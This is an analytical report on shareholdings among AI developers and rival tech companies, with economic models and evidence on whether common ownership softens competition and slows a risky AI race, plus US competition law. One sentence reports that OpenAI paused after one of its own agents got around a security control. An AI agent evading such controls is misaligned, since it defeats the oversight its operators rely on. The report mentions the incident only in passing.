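The most reliable figures are for Anthropic, which published a prospectus before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. Google and Amazon together owned nearly 30 per cent of the company after the listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, which uses figures from the final prospectus. Both hold Class N shares, which carry a claim on profit but no vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a single special share, which always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal matters, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Google and Amazon therefore can't use their shares to decide how fast Anthropic works, but they also supply much of its computing power, which could give them influence.

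Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its shareholding because it also owns convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for Anthropic shares at a fixed price. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* puts that price at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, so the notes should rise and fall in value almost exactly as shares would. Amazon can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 per cent, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing. If it converted them all, it would own 23.6 per cent of Anthropic.

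Google's stake in Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because employees and others have rights to shares that haven't been issued yet. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the company's value at the end of its first day of trading at $1.27 trillion on existing shares and $1.75 trillion with the unissued shares included. Google's 1.77 billion shares are just under 10 per cent of all shares, issued and unissued.

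OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, as Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut* reports, so its ownership is harder to establish. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated in March that Microsoft's stake had fallen from 27 to about 23 per cent as OpenAI issued new shares. Amazon had agreed to invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions, which may include a stock market listing and achieving artificial general intelligence. The first investment would give Amazon about 1.8 per cent of OpenAI, and the second would raise its stake to about 5.9 per cent. Siegler also put Microsoft's stake in Anthropic at 1.3 per cent, so Microsoft and Amazon each own part of both companies.

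OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. This gives Microsoft a second stake in OpenAI's success, and unlike a dividend, the payments are due even if OpenAI makes a loss.

The next table compares the main holdings with the market value of the companies that own them. It values the holdings using Anthropic's first-day closing price and the $1.25 trillion valuation of OpenAI that Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The owners' market values come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* for Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, and from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* for Microsoft. The OpenAI rows are rough because they apply Siegler's March percentages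 to a November valuation.

| Holding | Size | Approximate value | As a share of the holder's own value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | $172 billion | 5% | None |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | $189 billion | 7% | None |
| Amazon in Anthropic, with all notes converted | 23.6% | $338 billion | 12% | None |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | about 23% | $290 billion | 8% | Not a controlling stake |
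| Amazon in OpenAI | 1.8% to 5.9% | $23 billion to $74 billion | 1% to 3% | Not a controlling stake |

Alphabet's and Amazon's market values include businesses such as search, shopping and cloud computing, so their stakes in Anthropic are larger relative to their AI businesses than to the whole companies. If a fifth of Alphabet's $3.49 trillion market value came from its own models, its Anthropic shares would be worth about a quarter as much as those models. Amazon's Nova models probably make up a much smaller share of its value, and its claim on Anthropic may well be worth more than Nova.

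These holdings already affect the owners' reported profits. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It booked $62.9 billion on all its private investments in the first nine months, which Lichtenberg attributes mostly to Anthropic. An Amazon manager who cares only about the company's accounts therefore has a reason to welcome Anthropic's success. Most of these gains are on paper, though, and depend on what investors think Anthropic is worth.

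Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, may personally hold a stake in Anthropic, a competitor. Semafor relays a report that he was an early investor, but the size of his holding isn't public. A personal holding could matter more than a corporate one of the same value, because the person who sets the pace of research would also receive the money.

### What Google would gain if Anthropic led

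Suppose leading in AI would add $2 trillion to a company's value. If Google led, its shareholders would gain the full $2 trillion. If Anthropic led, Google's 13.4 per cent stake would gain $268 billion, which is $1.732 trillion less. The stake therefore lowers Google's enmity (e) from 1 to 0.87 and leaves Anthropic's unchanged.

Anthropic would probably also buy more computing power from Google if Anthropic led. If this brought Google another $100 billion in profit, Google's enmity would fall to 0.82. The additional business would have to bring in $732 billion to halve the gap between winning and losing for Google. The purchases that Anthropic has already promised don't count, because it owes that money whoever leads.

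The example so far leaves out the losses that defeat could bring to Google's existing businesses. Customers might leave its search engine or cloud service for products built on Claude. Because Google's stake in Anthropic is 13.4 per cent, Anthropic would have to gain about $7.50 in value to offset each dollar Google lost. If Alphabet's value fell by a tenth, or $349 billion, Anthropic would have to gain $2.6 trillion, roughly tripling in value, for Google to break even.

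In the original race model, a one-way stake of this size would reduce the risk of disaster very little. With two developers, no information about capabilities and µ = 0.5, the risk would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent. Gan's model is more favourable. If Google, Anthropic and a third lab were otherwise alike, the threshold for another month of delay to be worthwhile for Google would fall from 8.3 to about 6.8 per cent, mainly because a catastrophe would destroy its Anthropic shares as well as its own business. The other two labs' thresholds wouldn't change.

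### Investments tied to computing power

Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and supply it with chips and data centres. Before the listing, Google had invested about $23 billion and Amazon about $18 billion, and Google then bought another $10 billion of shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. These commitments are nearly four times Google's investment and six times Amazon's.

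Both companies also collect fees when their cloud customers buy access to Claude. In 2025, the fees came to about 16 cents per dollar of these sales, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

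The fees give the cloud companies a reason to want Anthropic to sell more, but the effect of the spending commitments is less obvious. Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage", so Google and Amazon would still collect the money if Anthropic slowed its research and left some chips idle. They would lose only the further contracts Anthropic might have signed if it had grown fast.

Some of the investment depends directly on growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out both sets of figures, so outsiders can't tell how much growth the targets require. A contract written to encourage caution might instead release money when Anthropic passed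 safety tests.

### Suppliers that own shares in several developers

Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry and doesn't depend on any one developer winning. Siegler estimated it owned about 4 per cent of OpenAI and 2.6 per cent of Anthropic in March. In November, Nvidia invested another $10 billion in Anthropic through a private sale of shares alongside its Nasdaq listing. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the other buyers as Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

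As a shareholder in both developers, Nvidia has much the same interest as a fund that invests in both, and little reason to want either to hurry. But Nvidia also sells chips, and a race makes developers want more of them. TheZvi quotes a report that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies. Nvidia would probably lose sales if all its customers slowed down together, so its combined interests may favour a faster race even though its shares alone do not.

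Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips, at 9 per cent interest in normal conditions. As a lender, Broadcom would mainly want Anthropic to survive and repay. It would therefore have reason to fear a disaster at Anthropic, or one elsewhere that would bring the industry down, but it would gain much less than a shareholder if Anthropic did very well.

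### Funds that invest in both sides

Venture capital firms traditionally avoided investing in direct competitors. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* reported that the largest firms were abandoning this rule as the two companies raised enormous sums. Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor since 2021, was about to invest in Anthropic, as was Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever. The Los Angeles Times version, *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors*, adds that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that already backed OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, was also in talks to invest in Anthropic. Iconiq, an Anthropic investor, acquired its OpenAI shares when OpenAI bought a company that Iconiq had backed.

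Later in the year, *Wired* used data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investments, to count the firms that had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It found roughly 90, according to NDTV, making up almost 42 per cent of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's. By September the number had reached at least 95, according to a *New York Times* count summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026).

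The 42 per cent figure counts a firm with a tiny holding the same as Microsoft, so it doesn't measure how much of the two companies the shared investors own. Many of the holdings are small. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists Sequoia's investment in Anthropic as $3 billion, well under 1 per cent of the company, and values Iconiq's stake at $17 billion, less than 2 per cent. Anthropic's founders control just over half the votes, so these firms couldn't direct its managers even if they all voted together.

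Some firms still refuse to back both OpenAI and Anthropic. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital have invested only in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures only in Anthropic. A common worry is that an investor in both companies might pass confidential information from one to the other. Some firms that do back both assign separate partners to each investment and forbid them from sharing what they learn, and OpenAI gives certain financial data only to investors above a minimum size. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for a common owner to find out whether one company is cutting corners on safety or to reassure the other that it isn't.

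The investors don't talk as though they want a less intense race. In 2024, Altimeter's founder, Brad Gerstner, dismissed concerns about conflicts of interest by saying that great companies "win or lose on the field". In The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026), an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic compared their share prices, argued that Anthropic was the cheaper purchase, and worried that OpenAI might end up "in no man's land". The investor was weighing one investment against the other and gave no sign of wanting the companies to slow down together.

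### Have the owners slowed down?

There seems to be no public example of a developer slowing its research, or sharing safety work, because it owned part of a rival. Google and Amazon developed models to compete with Anthropic's during the three years in which they built up their stakes in the company. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses that buy Claude, and Amazon offers Claude alongside its own Nova models.

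Both companies have helped Anthropic by renting it chips and reselling its models. This is at least consistent with the argument for shared stakes, since a company that regarded Anthropic's success as a pure loss might have refused. But a cloud company would want such a large customer even if it owned none of the customer's shares. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, has no reported stake in Anthropic, yet it sells Anthropic computing power for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, as Cape Fear Advisors note in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The money alone seems to be enough to make a developer help a rival.

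Competition over prices may have weakened, though the evidence is thin. Lee Hepner, whose analysis for the newsletter *BIG* appears in iXBT's *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга*, argues that Google gains from Anthropic's success as its investor and supplier but loses as its competitor. Such links could reduce the incentive to cut prices, but the investments alone don't prove that the companies are deliberately avoiding competition. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first, or use what they learn about Anthropic's business to compete with it. Companies list possible dangers in a prospectus partly for legal protection, so the warning isn't evidence that either has happened.

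The developers in which other companies hold stakes have kept racing too. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and Sequoia, all of which also back Anthropic. By April it was reorganising to win business customers from Anthropic, and its chief revenue officer told staff that "the market is ours to win". According to TheZvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. It plans to use its AI to build better AI, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

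This behaviour suggests that having many investors in common, most with small holdings, hasn't been enough to restrain OpenAI or Anthropic. It isn't evidence against one-way stakes, which give only the holder a reason to slow down, because neither company is the holder.

OpenAI's pause in September is the most visible recent case of a developer holding back. A stake in a rival is unlikely to explain it, because OpenAI has no reported stake in Google or Anthropic and paused after one of its own agents got around a security control.

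### Why the evidence is inconclusive

Google, Amazon and Microsoft would probably have kept racing whether or not shared stakes work, because their holdings are one-way and modest relative to the companies' total value. Even if the holdings had reduced risk by two points, as in the original race model, the change would be impossible to detect from outside. Nobody has yet tried anything like a mutual stake of 25 per cent between two leading developers, and the lack of visible restraint under smaller holdings is weak evidence of how such a stake would work.

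The reasons for buying the shares make the evidence even harder to interpret. Siegler calls the investments "clear hedges" on the big companies' own AI work. A company that hedges may already doubt that it will win, and that doubt might change its behavior even without the shares. Google and Amazon also wanted to sell computing power, so if either began competing less fiercely with Anthropic, it might be protecting a customer, its investment or both.

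Researchers also have no good comparison group for estimating how Google would have behaved without its stake in Anthropic. Google has been investing in Anthropic for most of the time the two have competed, and developers without stakes in rivals differ from Google in size, products and finances. Comparing Google before and after it invested is unreliable because competition in AI grew much fiercer over the same years, which could hide any calming effect of the stake.

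Anthropic's listing should make part of the argument easier to test. When Anthropic releases a strong model, researchers can now see how far its share price rises and whether Alphabet's falls. Alphabet's price already reflects its Anthropic shares and the computing power it sells to Anthropic. Whether the price usually rose or fell on such news would therefore show whether these were worth more or less to Google than what it lost as a competitor. This would measure Google's financial incentive, but not whether its managers respond to it. Internal documents would be better evidence of that, particularly any that mention the Anthropic shares in a decision about when to release Gemini or how long to test it. Such documents could come out in litigation, which is how the public learned in March 2025 that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic.

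## Has shared ownership softened competition in other industries?

Economists have studied partial ownership of competitors since the 1980s, mainly because they worry that it raises prices. Their theory predicts that a company competes less hard against a rival whose profits it shares, which is the idea behind shared stakes. But economists still disagree about whether common ownership raised American air fares, studies of research spending have mixed results, and there is very little evidence about safety.

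### Why a part-owner competes less hard

*Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation* (Shelegia and Spiegel, 2023) cites a 1986 paper by Reynolds and Snapp as one of several showing that cross-holdings can soften competition. In Reynolds and Snapp's type of model, each company decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose firms A and B make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If neither owns a stake in the other, each produces 40 units and the price is 40. Another unit would bring A about 40 in revenue but lower the price of its other 40 units by 1 each, so A has nothing to gain. The extra unit would also reduce B's revenue by about 40, which A ignores.

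If each company owns a fifth of the other, A counts a fifth of B's loss, so it produces less. With mutual cross-holdings of size h, the price settles at

120(1 + h)/(3 + h).

When h = 0.2, the price is 45 and each company produces 37.5 units. A monopoly would charge 60, so the cross-holdings raise the price a quarter of the way from ordinary competition to monopoly.

If A owns a fifth of B but B owns none of A, A cuts its output to 34.3 units and B raises its own to 42.9, which makes up for half of A's cut. There was no such offset in the earlier example from the original race model, where a one-way stake made both developers more careful.

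### The modified concentration index

Regulators often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. This is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly between two companies scores 50² + 50² = 5,000.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, treats companies as independent even if the same people own them. A modified version adds points for shared ownership. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) set out a framework for judging partial ownership much as one would judge a merger, and most later studies of common ownership use the paper's version of the index.

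The index depends on how much weight each company puts on its rival's profit relative to its own. For company A, this weight is

w = Σ(votes in A × share of B) / Σ(votes in A × share of A),

where the sums run over A's shareholders. An investor with many votes in A and a large part of B raises w, and one with many votes in A and nothing in B lowers it. For two companies with equal weights, shared ownership adds 2 × w × the product of their market shares.

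Suppose two airlines each carry half the passengers on a route, and an investment fund owns 10 per cent of the shares and votes in each. Each airline may also have a large shareholder who owns no shares in the other, and the remaining shareholders are too small to matter.

| Separate large shareholder in each airline | Weight on the rival's profit | Points added | Modified index |
|---|---|---|---|
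| Owns 20% | 0.2 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Owns 10% | 0.5 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| None | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

In the top row, the weight is (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2, the same as for mutual cross-holdings of a fifth. In the bottom row, the index counts the route as a monopoly, although the fund owns only a tenth of each airline. This follows from the assumption that small shareholders have no influence and that managers serve the remaining shareholders. The same 10 per cent holdings can look harmless or alarming depending on who else owns shares, and an error about who controls a company can change the result a lot.

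### The dispute over air fares

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used the modified index to study US domestic flights from 2001 to 2014. Airlines suit this kind of study because fare and passenger data are public for every route. The economists could treat each route as a separate market and compare an airline's fares on the same route over time. They had over a million observations, each an airline's average fare on one route in one quarter.

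The airlines' shareholders overlapped heavily. In late 2016, the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines held almost half its shares, and all seven were among the ten largest shareholders of Southwest. In 2014, common ownership added about 2,000 points to the concentration index on the average route, weighted by passengers. Under the US merger guidelines of the time, regulators presumed that a merger adding more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market would probably increase market power.

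Azar and colleagues found that airline fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. That is a large effect for an industry whose net profit margin in 2015 was 4 per cent. Passenger numbers also fell where common ownership rose, whereas they should have risen if investors had been buying shares in airlines whose routes were becoming more popular.

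A correlation of this kind can still mislead, since investors choose which shares to buy. Azar and colleagues therefore studied the asset manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competitor, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so expectations about fares are unlikely to have driven the purchase. Combining the portfolios increased common ownership on some routes more than on others, and fares rose more where the increase was larger. From this comparison, they estimated that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10 to 12 per cent. The acquisition itself accounted for about half a percentage point of that.

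Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that the main correlation is probably spurious. The index combines ownership with market shares, and an airline's share of a route can move with fares for reasons unrelated to its shareholders. The index was still strongly correlated with fares when they calculated it with real market shares and invented ownership, but not when they used real ownership and artificial market shares.

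Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022) found a flaw in this test in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”*. Dennis and colleagues held each airline's market share at its level in one chosen quarter, but set it to zero whenever the airline wasn't flying the route. Suppose two airlines each have half the market on a route and one leaves. The test then sets the departed airline's market share to zero but keeps the other's at 50 per cent, so the index changes even if no investor has bought or sold stock.

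Azar and colleagues built a replacement measure that tracks changes in ownership only among airlines present in two successive quarters, and found that it was positively correlated with fares. Their new estimates imply that 2,000 points of common ownership are associated with fares about 5 to 7 per cent higher, compared with 4 per cent in the simplest version of the original analysis.

The reply seems to answer the objection about market shares, but it doesn't prove that common ownership caused the higher fares. Azar and colleagues make no causal claim for this part of their work, because ownership may also respond to conditions in the industry. The case for a causal effect rests more on the BlackRock comparison, which uses much less of the variation in the data.

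Two of the other objections are harder to settle. In half the quarters studied, at least one major airline was bankrupt, and shareholders of a bankrupt company may lose their control over it, their claim on its profit, or both. Dennis and colleagues find a much weaker correlation when they allow for this. Azar and colleagues agree that it weakens under those assumptions, but object that Dennis and colleagues assign the lost rights to nobody, when somebody must hold them. Leaving out the affected quarters made little difference in the original study.

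The other objection is to how Azar and colleagues measured investors' influence. They measured control by votes, but investors can also put pressure on managers by talking to them or threatening to sell. When Dennis and colleagues assumed that control worked in these ways, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, O'Brien (2019) takes the view that it is unsettled how ownership turns into control, and that the empirical work is only loosely connected to the theory.

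The evidence from breakfast cereal differs from the evidence on air fares. In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) used American supermarket data to test whether manufacturers maximised their own profits or served their overlapping shareholders. The data fitted own-profit maximisation better, though the effect on prices could have been large if the manufacturers had served those shareholders.

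### Owners of the whole economy

What else the shareholders own may also matter. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* re-examines the airlines and finds that increases in shared ownership among airlines are associated with higher fares, while increases in shared ownership between airlines and companies in other industries are associated with lower fares. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, is associated with lower fares overall, although this result isn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

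This fits a theory in which an investor who owns part of almost everything loses if one industry restricts its output, because companies elsewhere sell less. By the same reasoning, an investor that owned only AI developers would count a disaster's damage to the developers, while a fund that also owned banks, hospitals and power companies would also count the damage to those. Such a fund would come closer to representing the outsiders whom the joint-profit benchmark leaves out, though it would still count their losses only where those losses reduced some company's profit. It would also lose more from a delay in useful AI, so it wouldn't always favour caution.

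### When common owners want more research

A race to build AI resembles a research contest more than a price war. López and Vives studied companies that spend money on research to lower their costs, and found that the effect of overlapping ownership depends on spillovers, or how much a company's research helps its rivals. When spillovers are high enough, more overlap increases both research and output. When they are intermediate, it increases research but reduces output, and when they are low, it reduces both.

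Suppose a shared stake leads a company to put a weight of 0.5 on its rival's profit, and the company is considering a project that costs 10. If the project would earn the company 8 and the rival 6, the company values it at 8 + 3 = 11 and goes ahead, though it would have refused without the stake. If the project would instead earn the company 12, partly by taking 6 from the rival, the company values it at 12 − 3 = 9 and drops a project it would otherwise have pursued.

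For AI, this suggests that shared stakes could affect safety research and capability research differently. A developer that finds a better way to detect deception in its models can publish the method for every other developer to use. A technique for training a stronger model is often worth most if rivals don't have it. Stakes in rivals would encourage the publishable safety work and discourage the secret capability work. But some safety techniques are commercial secrets, and some capability research spreads quickly when staff change jobs.

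The evidence from actual companies is mixed. According to Shelegia and Spiegel, Antón and colleagues found that listed US companies with more common ownership had fewer patents, weighted by citations, when their products were close substitutes, but more when technology spilled over easily. This is roughly what López and Vives would predict. But Shelegia and Spiegel also summarise a study by Lewellen and Lowry of mergers between financial institutions. These mergers caused large and lasting increases in common ownership, yet the study found no sign of any effect on research spending.

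### A research race with cross-holdings

Shelegia and Spiegel's own model is unusually close to the AI case because research is uncertain and the two companies can hold unequal stakes in each other. Each company chooses how much to invest in an innovation, and investing more raises its chance of success. The companies then compete on price. A company profits only if it succeeds and its rival fails, because competition removes the profit if both succeed or both fail.

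As in the earlier models, a stake in the rival makes winning less attractive to the firm that holds it, which Shelegia and Spiegel call the cannibalization effect. But there is also a price effect, because the loser's stake in the winner lets the winner charge more, which makes winning more attractive. When only A succeeds, B has the higher cost but can still undercut A by selling slightly above that cost. If B owns a fifth of A, it prefers to leave the market to A unless A's price is more than 25 per cent above B's cost. At exactly 25 per cent, B would earn 25 for every 100 of cost by undercutting A, the same as its fifth of A's revenue of 125.

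Suppose a sole winner earns 100 without shared stakes, and research that succeeds with probability x costs 100x². The table shows what each company chooses in equilibrium. The last row assumes that customers buy the same amount at the higher price, which raises the prize to 125.

| Arrangement | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 33% | 33% |
| A owns a fifth of B, prize fixed | 29% | 36% |
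| Each owns a fifth of the other, prize fixed | 31% | 31% |
| Each owns a fifth of the other, prize rises to 125 | 36% | 36% |

In the second row, A slows down but B speeds up, because A's smaller effort makes B more likely to win alone. Shelegia and Spiegel find more generally that raising one company's stake in the other lowers the holder's investment and raises the rival's. If AI developers responded similarly, Google's stake in Anthropic might slow Google down and speed Anthropic up.

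The last row is more troubling for the argument. The companies own stakes in each other, yet both try harder than they would without them, because the stakes increase the prize as well as dividing it. The calculations in earlier sections kept the prize fixed. If shared stakes also let the leading AI developer charge more, the prize would grow, which could cancel some or all of the benefit. Larger stakes reduce this problem, because once the winner can charge the full monopoly price, increasing the stakes further only discourages investment.

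The model covers how hard companies try to innovate, not how safely, and its companies compete only once. It also assumes that they sell identical products. AI developers' products differ, so undercutting might hurt a winner less even without shared ownership, and the price effect could be smaller.

### Drug development

The pharmaceutical industry provides some direct evidence on whether companies compete less when they share owners. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol studied whether makers of generic drugs entered a market when a branded drug lost its legal protection. A generic company was less likely to enter if its shareholders also owned more of the branded drug's manufacturer. This probably meant higher prices for patients, but shared stakes between AI developers are supposed to produce the same kind of restraint.

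Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, found that venture capital firms that invested in competing drug start-ups tended to hold back projects and withhold money at the one that was behind. This could avoid paying twice for similar research. An AI race would need a similar effect, because the original race model suggests that the leader can be more careful when the runner-up has less reason to overtake.

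Venture capital firms often sit on a small start-up's board and decide whether it gets its next round of funding, which gives them much more influence than a passive stake would. A shareholder in OpenAI or Anthropic can't stop the company's research by refusing to invest again, since plenty of others are willing. The result therefore supports shared ownership with control more than passive stakes.

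### Safety and pollution

There seem to be very few studies of common ownership and accidents or product safety. One reason may be that safety is harder to study than prices. Azar and colleagues could compare thousands of routes because an airline charges different fares on each. But an airline's maintenance standards apply across its whole fleet, so a similar study of safety could compare perhaps a dozen airlines. Serious accidents are also too rare to show small differences between them.

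Pollution has been studied more. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal (2021) found that the three large index-fund managers concentrated their discussions on large, high-emission companies in which they held significant stakes, and that companies in which they owned more shares later emitted less carbon. This is an association, and the managers' public commitments to act on climate change may explain it better than their financial interests do. The study also measured how much of each company the three managers owned, not how much its owners overlapped with those of its competitors. Still, the findings suggest that diversified shareholders can influence a company's behaviour towards outsiders if they try.

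In theory, softer competition could either improve or harm safety. A company that faces less competition can afford more testing and loses fewer customers by delaying a product. But it also has less reason to fear losing customers to a safer competitor, which would weaken the race to the top that Amodei describes.

### From air fares to AI

Even if common ownership raised air fares, it might not make AI developers more careful. Airlines can see each other's new fares almost immediately, so two airlines that would both gain from higher fares can raise them in small, reversible steps. AI developers usually can't see whether a rival has shortened a safety test, which could make it harder for them to coordinate in the same way.

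Azar and colleagues' explanation may also fit AI developers badly. They suggest that managers may settle for a quieter life when nobody presses them to compete harder, so common owners wouldn't need to tell them to compete less. This applies to managers who would relax if left alone, but the people who run the leading AI companies mostly seem to want to build the technology quickly for their own reasons, and many of their investors want fast growth.

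Even if common ownership turned out to have no effect on prices, deliberate cross-holdings could still work. The dispute over the airline studies is about whether a fund's other holdings influence managers at companies in which it owns a few per cent. A cross-holding doesn't depend on that influence, because the company itself profits when its rival succeeds. Shelegia and Spiegel report that several studies, including one of the Dutch financial sector, give some support to the prediction that cross-holdings reduce competition. These studies make it more plausible that a company responds to a stake in its rival, but they concern competition for customers, so they don't show that it would respond by taking more care.

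Companies with shared stakes can also choose where to compete less. Two AI developers might stop undercutting each other's subscription prices, because that is easy to monitor and immediately profitable, but keep racing to build the most capable model. Their customers would pay more, and the larger profits from leading could intensify the race.

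## What would competition law allow?

A shared stake is meant to make AI safer by making two developers compete less hard, and competition law exists largely to stop companies from arranging that. Suppose someone at developer A writes in an internal memo that the company can spend three more months on testing because it owns a fifth of developer B. The memo would be good evidence that the stake was working, but a government lawyer could also use it to argue that a court should undo the stake.

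No court has ruled on a mutual holding between leading AI developers, so any answer depends on general competition rules. Under those rules, a deal in which A and B each buy 20 per cent of the other has some chance of being allowed in Europe and less chance in the United States.

### US merger law

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits a company from buying "any part" of another's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The buyer doesn't have to gain control. In 1957, the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23 per cent stake in General Motors, one of its customers. Giving up voting rights may not make a stake lawful. In 2005, a federal appeals court revived the government's case against Dairy Farmers of America. The cooperative owned half of each of two competing dairies, but no longer had a vote in one of them.

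The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce these rules. Their 2023 merger guidelines describe three ways a minority stake can harm competition. The buyer may influence the other company, see its secrets, or have less reason to compete with it. A passive stake avoids the first two problems but not the third, because the purpose of a shared stake is to give developers less reason to compete.

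The modified concentration index shows roughly how a 20 per cent holding would affect measured concentration. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that a White House official, Ryan Baasch, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March. If five developers had equal shares of the market, the ordinary index would be 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them each held 20 per cent of the other, that would add 2 × 0.2 × 20 × 20 = 160 points.

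Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. The example exceeds both limits, and the holdings would have to fall to 12.5 per cent to add only 100 points. But the presumption doesn't apply automatically to minority stakes, and market shares in AI are hard to define. Baasch thought concentration in AI was not currently a problem.

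A and B could reply that the public gains more from safety than it loses from weaker competition. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of defence in a 1963 bank merger case, holding that a merger which substantially lessens competition is unlawful even if it has wider social or economic benefits. Courts do sometimes consider whether a deal improves the product. If customers wanted safer AI and the stake led to it, A and B could argue that competition had not suffered overall. This argument would be much weaker for precautions that protect people who aren't customers.

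### The exception for investors

Section 7 exempts shares bought "solely for investment", provided the buyer doesn't use them to lessen competition. An ordinary passive investor can rely on this exemption. A developer that bought shares to reduce its own incentive to race would have another purpose, and if it announced that purpose, it would probably lose the exemption.

Competition law may treat a stake in a rival more leniently if it was bought for profit than if it was bought for safety. A developer could avoid saying why it bought the stake, but then its rival and the public would have less reason to believe that the stake would make the developer more careful.

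A current case tests how far the exception protects shareholders with a public purpose. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the fund managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production for the sake of the climate. The FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the states' legal arguments in May 2025, and a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed that August. The managers deny the allegations. The complaint concerns active pressure on the coal companies, so a silent shareholder would be in a better position. But the agencies' support for the states suggests that a worthy goal would not protect investors who told AI developers to slow down.

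### Filings and directors

A company that wants to buy voting shares worth more than about $134 million, the 2026 threshold, must usually notify both agencies in advance and wait 30 days, or longer if they ask for more information. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a fifth of the company would cost $250 billion.

Holdings of up to 10 per cent bought solely for investment are exempt from filing, but the agencies generally don't accept that a competitor qualifies. Shares without a vote for directors need no filing, however large the holding. A and B could therefore exchange non-voting shares without telling the government in advance. Section 7 would still apply, and the agencies could challenge the holdings years later.

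Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once, with exceptions when the competing sales are small. A's chief executive couldn't join B's board. The antitrust agencies also object when a company places different representatives on two competing boards. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer's seat at OpenAI in July 2024, while regulators were examining the relationship. A passive stake doesn't raise this problem because it comes without a board seat.

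### Agreements between competitors

An exchange of shares is an agreement between competitors, so it also falls under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without weighing their effects. They judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which compares the benefits to competition with the harm.

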